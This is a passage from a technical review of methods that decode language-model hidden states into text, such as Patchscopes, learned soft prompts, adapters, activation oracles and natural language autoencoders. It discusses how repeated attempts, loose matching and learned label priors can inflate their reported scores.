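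Neighbouring target layers often produce similar text, so real outputs are not independent and the actual inflation should be smaller. Li and colleagues estimated the inflation with the shuffled version of PersonaQA, their dataset of made-up people. They gave a Llama model only the source text and the question, let it answer as many times as Patchscopes does, and counted any correct answer as a success. In another test, they applied Patchscopes to a model that had learned the original facts and scored the answers against the shuffled ones. That model had never seen the shuffled facts, so its vectors couldn't contain them.

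All three columns show the share of people for whom at least one output contained the shuffled fact:

| Attribute | Patchscopes, model trained on the shuffled facts | Patchscopes, model trained on the original facts | Repeated guesses from text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Food | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Music genre | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
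| Sport | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Board game | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Repeated guessing accounts for most of the Patchscopes scores on sports and board games. With a single attempt in the main test, the text-only model scored 3% on sports and 0% on games. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the text-only model's longer answers, which often exceeded the 20-token limit.

The middle column is even stronger evidence. Patchscopes scored almost the same whether or not the inspected model had learned the facts, so there is no sign that the correct answers came from the vectors. In the reverse test, vectors from the model trained on the shuffled facts produced the original board game for 47% of people and the game the model had learned for 27%.

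Loose matching adds to the problem. On the version of PersonaQA with invented words, Patchscopes scored just above zero with Ministral 8B, but Li and colleagues found that the supposed answer in the output was only part of a longer word. Such accidental matches will happen more often when a test allows more outputs.

The inflation is worse when there are fewer possible answers. In the tests on GPT-J-6B by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the cloze prompts scored 91.9% on the phase of a substance, compared with 73.8% for a trained probe. The answers are presumably "solid", "liquid" and "gas". Picking one at random at each of 28 target layers would almost certainly give the right answer at least once. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 47.8% on company CEOs, because there are many possible names.

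Pooling many outputs doesn't necessarily make the score steady. A rerun raised Li and colleagues' Patchscopes average by 11 points, even though each result already drew on 32 outputs. All six tasks improved, by 6 to 14 points. Random noise would probably have lowered some of them, so the two runs may have differed systematically.

"Any correct" is still a reasonable test of whether an answer can be decoded at at least one target layer, but the score needs a control with the same number of attempts, such as unrelated vectors patched into the same 32 layers. Another option is to choose one target layer using a separate set of vectors and score only that layer.

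### Choosing the best of many readings

Picking one reading from many is more useful in practice if the choice doesn't depend on knowing the answer. Kharlapenko and colleagues generated 32 explanations of each SAE feature by varying the vector length, then ranked them without knowing the answer, using self-similarity and entropy. With Llama 70B as the judge, the full set agreed with the existing labels for about 51% of features, and the three best-ranked explanations alone agreed for about 54%.

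This result seems odd at first, because three explanations chosen from the full set of 32 can't include a match that the full set lacks. The judge must have done something other than look for any match. Perhaps the many vague or contradictory explanations in the full set made a correct one easier to overlook, and the selection helped by removing them.

The selection also loses some correct explanations. Under strict marking of the hand-marked sample, the right explanation was outside the top three for 10 of the 39 features that both the prompt and the label got right. Under lenient marking, this happened for 5 of 35. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't report a score for one fixed length, so we can't tell how much their ranking improves on using a medium length for every feature.

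Selection is riskier when the researcher can see the answer. *Superscopes* (2025) multiplies hidden states by several factors before patching them and looks for the most interpretable result. With short texts such as "Red Hot Chili Peppers", some hidden states that had previously produced nonsense became interpretable, including one two layers earlier than where Patchscopes first identified the name. The name may well have been present in a weak form, but trying several factors also gives the model several chances to produce a name the researcher hopes for. A few examples can't show which explanation is right. Amplifying vectors from unrelated texts by the same factors would show how often a famous name appears by chance.

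Minder and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having GPT-5 mini choose the factor based on how well the tokens fit together, apparently without knowing the topic. The choice is still noisy. When they repeated it with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the three models' agreement on the factor was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Minder and colleagues suggest giving the agent the results for several factors instead of one.

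Their final score, the best of five token positions, can also mislead. They applied the method to Qwen3 1.7B after ordinary chat training, which is much broader than the other fine-tuning they studied. At one position, GPT-5 mini marked seven Chinese tokens as relevant, with meanings such as "under the circumstances" and "on this basis". It marked none at the other four. The best position therefore scores 35%, while the average over all five is 7%.

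The rule that GPT-5 mini must mark a token as relevant three times works in the opposite direction. Suppose its errors are independent. If it wrongly accepts an irrelevant token 10% of the time, only 0.1% of irrelevant tokens get through, but a relevant token it recognises 90% of the time passes only 73% of the time. Repeating the question also doesn't correct a tendency to be lenient, and GPT-5 mini marked more tokens as relevant than the other two models did.

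### Prompts that ask different things

The prompts in an ensemble can elicit different kinds of output. The "meaning" and repetition prompts of Kharlapenko and colleagues complement each other. For a feature that responds to "compile", a definition and a copy of the word would support each other, but a vote or an intersection would treat them as a disagreement because they have no words in common.

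Prompts with different formats should also share fewer errors than paraphrases do, which would lower ρ. Their failures still aren't independent, because some vectors have too little effect on the model under either prompt. A failure on both prompts is therefore weaker evidence that the feature has no clear meaning than two independent failures would be.

### Measuring the benefit directly

No study seems to have measured how much a reading of a patched vector varies with and without a prompt ensemble. The experiment would be fairly simple, and a forced choice would suit it well because it yields a single probability.

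1. Collect 1,000 vectors with known answers, such as the state of a door in a story. Keep the source layer, target layer, placeholder and vector length fixed.
2. Write 16 inspection prompts that ask for the same thing. For every vector and prompt, record the probability of the right answer. This takes 16,000 short runs and involves no random sampling.
3. Divide the prompts into separate groups of one, two, four or eight, and average the probabilities within each group. The groups must not overlap, because two groups that share prompts will agree partly for that reason.
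4. For each vector, measure how much the averages differ between groups of the same size. This shows how steady the reading is.
5. Compare the averages with the right answers. This shows how accurate the reading is, and how strongly the prompts' errors are correlated.
6. Repeat the test with vectors from unrelated texts. If larger groups also agree more closely about the state of a door that these texts never mention, their agreement comes from the prompts or the decoding model.

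The comparison should include the best single prompt, chosen on a separate set of vectors. An average of 16 prompts may beat a typical prompt but do worse than the best one, especially if some of the prompts barely work. The same data could be used to compare averages with votes. Testing the intersection would require saving each identity prompt's full token ranking and counting how many demonstration tokens and how many correct tokens the filter removes.

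## Can the prompt, or the model's response to it, be trained?

A researcher who can't find wording that works can use gradient descent to adjust the prompt, the vector before it is patched into the prompt, or the decoding model. Any of these adjustments can recover more than a handwritten prompt does, but the system may also learn what correct answers usually look like.

### Learning the prompt

A soft prompt is a series of trained vectors that takes the place of a written prompt, like the continuous prompts that Ramati and colleagues decoded. Pal and colleagues trained a separate soft prompt of ten vectors for each of GPT-J-6B's 28 layers. They patched a hidden state from the end of a text into the last position of the soft prompt, at the same layer, and adjusted only the ten vectors to minimise

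KL(prediction after the patch, prediction in the original text)

This measures how much the two sets of token probabilities differ. Nobody has to label anything, because the model's own predictions on the original text are the target.

The main test asked for the token after the next one. For "Madison Square Garden is located in", the patched run receives the vector from "in" and the word "New", and should predict "York". For comparison, Pal and colleagues tried four handwritten phrases, including "The multi-tokens present here are" and "The concepts in this hidden state listed are". These are the accuracies at layer 14, where the learned prompt did best:

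| Last token of the source text | Handwritten phrases | Learned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter than four characters | 21.8% | 46.9% |
| Four characters or longer | 18.0% | 52.1% |
| Punctuation | 16.6% | 47.8% |
| Number | 20.8% | 33.3% |

Together, the first two rows cover the whole test set and imply about 49% for the learned prompt and 20% for the handwritten phrases. A simple table of which token tends to follow which scored 20.1%, so at this layer the handwritten phrases did no better than a method that doesn't use the vector.

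Training on 10,000 examples could have taught the learned prompt general patterns of English, so some of its lead may not come from the vector. Running the prompt with vectors from unrelated texts would show how much. The test also used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average.

This experiment dates from 2023 and used one model and four rather awkward phrases. A better handwritten prompt might have narrowed the gap. Soft prompts also have drawbacks. People can't read them, and this one makes the model continue a text instead of describing a vector. Gradients can also guide a search for prompts made of real words, and Pal and colleagues cite work from 2019 that did this for ordinary prompts.

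### Keeping the words and adjusting the vector

Pepper and colleagues leave the "meaning" prompt as it is and keep the model frozen. They train only an adapter, a function that changes the vector before the patch. Their simplest useful version is

f(h) = α · h + b

Here α is a single number that sets the vector's length, and b is a constant vector that the adapter adds to every input. Llama 3.1 8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so this adapter has 4,097 parameters. The training data are vectors with known descriptions, such as SAE features with their labels. Training adjusts α and b until the frozen model gives those descriptions a high probability.

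| Test | Untrained prompt | Same prompt with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope features, 8B model, hit rate | 30.1% | 46.1% |
| Goodfire features, 8B model, hit rate | 36.4% | 59.2% |
| Goodfire features, 70B model, hit rate | 48.1% | 66.8% |
| Goodfire features, 70B model, detection F1 | 0.538 | 0.760 |
| Two-step questions whose unstated name appeared at least once | 56.4% | 91.0% |

On the three hit rates, the adapter also beat the existing labels, including those it was trained on. Pepper and colleagues compare this to a regression line, which can be more accurate than the noisy points used to fit it. The adapter made the name easier to spot in the two-step questions, where it appeared in 4.3% of the outputs with the adapter and 0.4% without, counting only cases where both methods found it.

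Almost all of the improvement comes from b. On Llama Scope features, the loss on held-out labels was 4.83 with no adapter, 4.54 with α alone and 1.79 with both α and b. The best larger adapter reached 1.62, so adding b accounts for about 85% of the largest improvement over no adapter. Because b is the same for every vector and sits at the placeholder, one could equally call it a one-token soft prompt.

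Part of this gain is only formatting. When Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, the model answered in capitals whenever the input vector was short enough for b to dominate. A lower loss can therefore mean that the answers look more like the labels without being more accurate.

The Wikipedia test described earlier avoids this problem. The adapter that raised the score there from 1.3% to 79.4% added only b, which can't distinguish between the nearly 50,000 topics. The frozen model must therefore have been able to name the topics from their vectors. The untrained setup had nothing to make the model treat an unfamiliar vector as something to describe. Better wording might help with this, but Pepper and colleagues kept the same template throughout, so their results don't show how much.

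An adapter works best on the kind of vector it was trained on. The adapter trained on Llama Scope features found the right Wikipedia topic only 8.7% of the time. On Gemma 2 9B, adapters trained on Wikipedia topics had hit rates of 16.5% to 26.1% on SAE features, below the untrained prompt's 28.5%.

### Training the decoding model

The third option is to change the decoding model's weights, which may add little to what an adapter achieves. Pepper and colleagues trained activation oracles on the same data, using small additions to the model's weights. The oracles identified 81.6% of the Wikipedia topics, compared with 82.9% for the largest adapter. On Goodfire features, the oracles had a hit rate of 62.3%, three percentage points above the small adapter.

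Trained decoders differ in what their prompts ask for:

| Method | Text around the vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA and activation oracles | One or more placeholders and a question of the researcher's choice | An answer to the question |
| SAEVerbalizer | An announcement that a vector will be injected, then "The target concept is:" | A label of up to 15 tokens |
| Natural language autoencoders | An instruction to act as a "meticulous AI researcher", the vector between two tags, and a request for an explanation | Two or three short passages |

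LatentQA introduced LIT. Its training data matches vectors from a conversation with questions whose answers are known from an earlier instruction. For example, a user tells the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, and the decoder must later answer a question about how the assistant engages the user.

In SAEVerbalizer, Meng and colleagues use a fixed prompt and train only the layers above the injection, on up to 48,000 labeled features. Training on 1,500 examples raised the score on the standard set from 1.6% to 36.4%, and training on 48,000 raised it to 52.3%.

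Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, also use a fixed prompt. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* by Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gives the exact wording for the publicly released models. An untrained copy of the model answered the prompt with nonsense when a vector from a later layer replaced the placeholder's embedding, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the copy on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions from which a second model could rebuild the vector.

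Those summaries consisted of short paragraphs with bold headings, and the decoder kept this style throughout the later training. Because a trained decoder learns its output format from the training data, its prompt can be much plainer than an untrained description prompt, which relies on demonstrations to set the format. But training takes computing time. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, whereas an adapter for an 8B model takes four to six hours on one.

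### Does training remove the dependence on wording?

Meng and colleagues compared their default prompt with four rewordings, using the same scoring and sets of features as in their injection tests.

| Change to the prompt | Standard set (1,000) | Stricter set (1,000) | Low-numbered features (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |
| Instruction mentions SAE features | 53.2 | 55.0 | 79.5 |
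| Adds "Answer with a specific label." | 52.2 | 54.9 | 78.0 |
| Ends in "The intervention represents:" | 53.7 | 54.4 | 81.5 |
| Ends in "The injected intervention reveals:" | 53.1 | 55.5 | 80.0 |

The best and worst wordings differ by 1.5 points on the standard set, 1.7 on the stricter set and 3.5 on the low-numbered features. With one training run per wording, differences this small could be due to chance. By comparison, Li and colleagues found that rewording lowered the score of LIT, another trained decoder, by 4.4 points on average.

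The two experiments tested different things, though. Li and colleagues changed the question after training, whereas Meng and colleagues trained a new model for each wording and tested it on that wording. Their result shows that a model can learn to respond to any of the five prompts, but not that a model trained on one would work with another.

The trained model may not follow the prompt's instructions, because the prompt was identical for every training example and following it could not help the model tell one feature from another. The model might ignore the words altogether, in which case rewording would be harmless, or it might rely on the exact sequence of tokens as a signal to start describing, in which case a small change could break it. Running each of the five trained models on the other four prompts would settle this without further training.

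Decoders that answer questions see many wordings in training but remain sensitive to how a question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles and report that simple rewordings shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. Their example compares "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether it answered "out of ethical concern". These questions differ in more than phrasing, because the second suggests an answer.

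Training can also lead an oracle to ignore the question. Some of these oracles first learned to reproduce the text preceding a vector, then learned to answer questions. With two or three million examples of the first task, they ignored the question in one of the tests and tried to reproduce the text instead.

### Learning to guess

Training a decoder on labels also teaches it which labels are common. Pepper and colleagues showed this by giving their adapters a vector of zeros, so that only the bias b remained. An adapter trained on Llama Scope labels produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics", and one trained on Wikipedia topics produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". Both look like real readings, and the second is specific enough to be convincing.

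Without such training, a prompt can still lead to a guess, as the tests with invented people showed, but the guess comes from the model's general knowledge and from words the researcher can see and change. A trained decoder's learned tendencies are in its weights or adapter, so the researcher has to look for them with controls such as the vector of zeros.

The number of trained parameters limits how elaborate the guessing can become. The small adapter treats all directions alike, so it can learn a typical answer but can't memorise which vectors go with which labels. An adapter with 16.8 million parameters apparently memorised these pairings, since its loss on Llama Scope features was 0.64 on the training data and 1.74 on new features. Fine-tuning a decoding model can involve far more parameters.

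Common scoring methods may not detect when the decoder is guessing. The judge in the SAEVerbalizer tests accepts an explanation if it is broader or narrower than the reference label, or strongly associated with it. The test features were also unusually clear. In a check of 200 random features, Meng and colleagues found that only 11.5% had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label, so they filtered out the rest. A score of 52.3% is therefore weak evidence of how the decoder performs on the many features without a clear meaning, which it will still label confidently.

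Natural language autoencoders don't depend on labels after their initial training, but they also produce false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They also give more weight to the autoencoders' unprompted descriptions than to an oracle's answers, because a question gives the oracle a cue for guessing the answer.

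Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the released autoencoders to describe how fine-tuning had changed a model's hidden states. Words such as "book" and "song" appeared in the descriptions regardless of the fine-tuning topic. A researcher who examined only one model could easily mistake these words for a finding, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend comparing the descriptions with those for other fine-tuned models.

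Blasi Núñez and colleagues' other main experiment is good evidence that the decoder does more than guess. They combined the vectors of single words, as in France plus Baghdad minus Paris, which should give Iraq. When the vectors came from the words' own positions, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word across four models. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Some answers might come from one word alone, since a description of "Baghdad" may well mention Iraq. But when they excluded such cases, the figure was still 77% to 82%.
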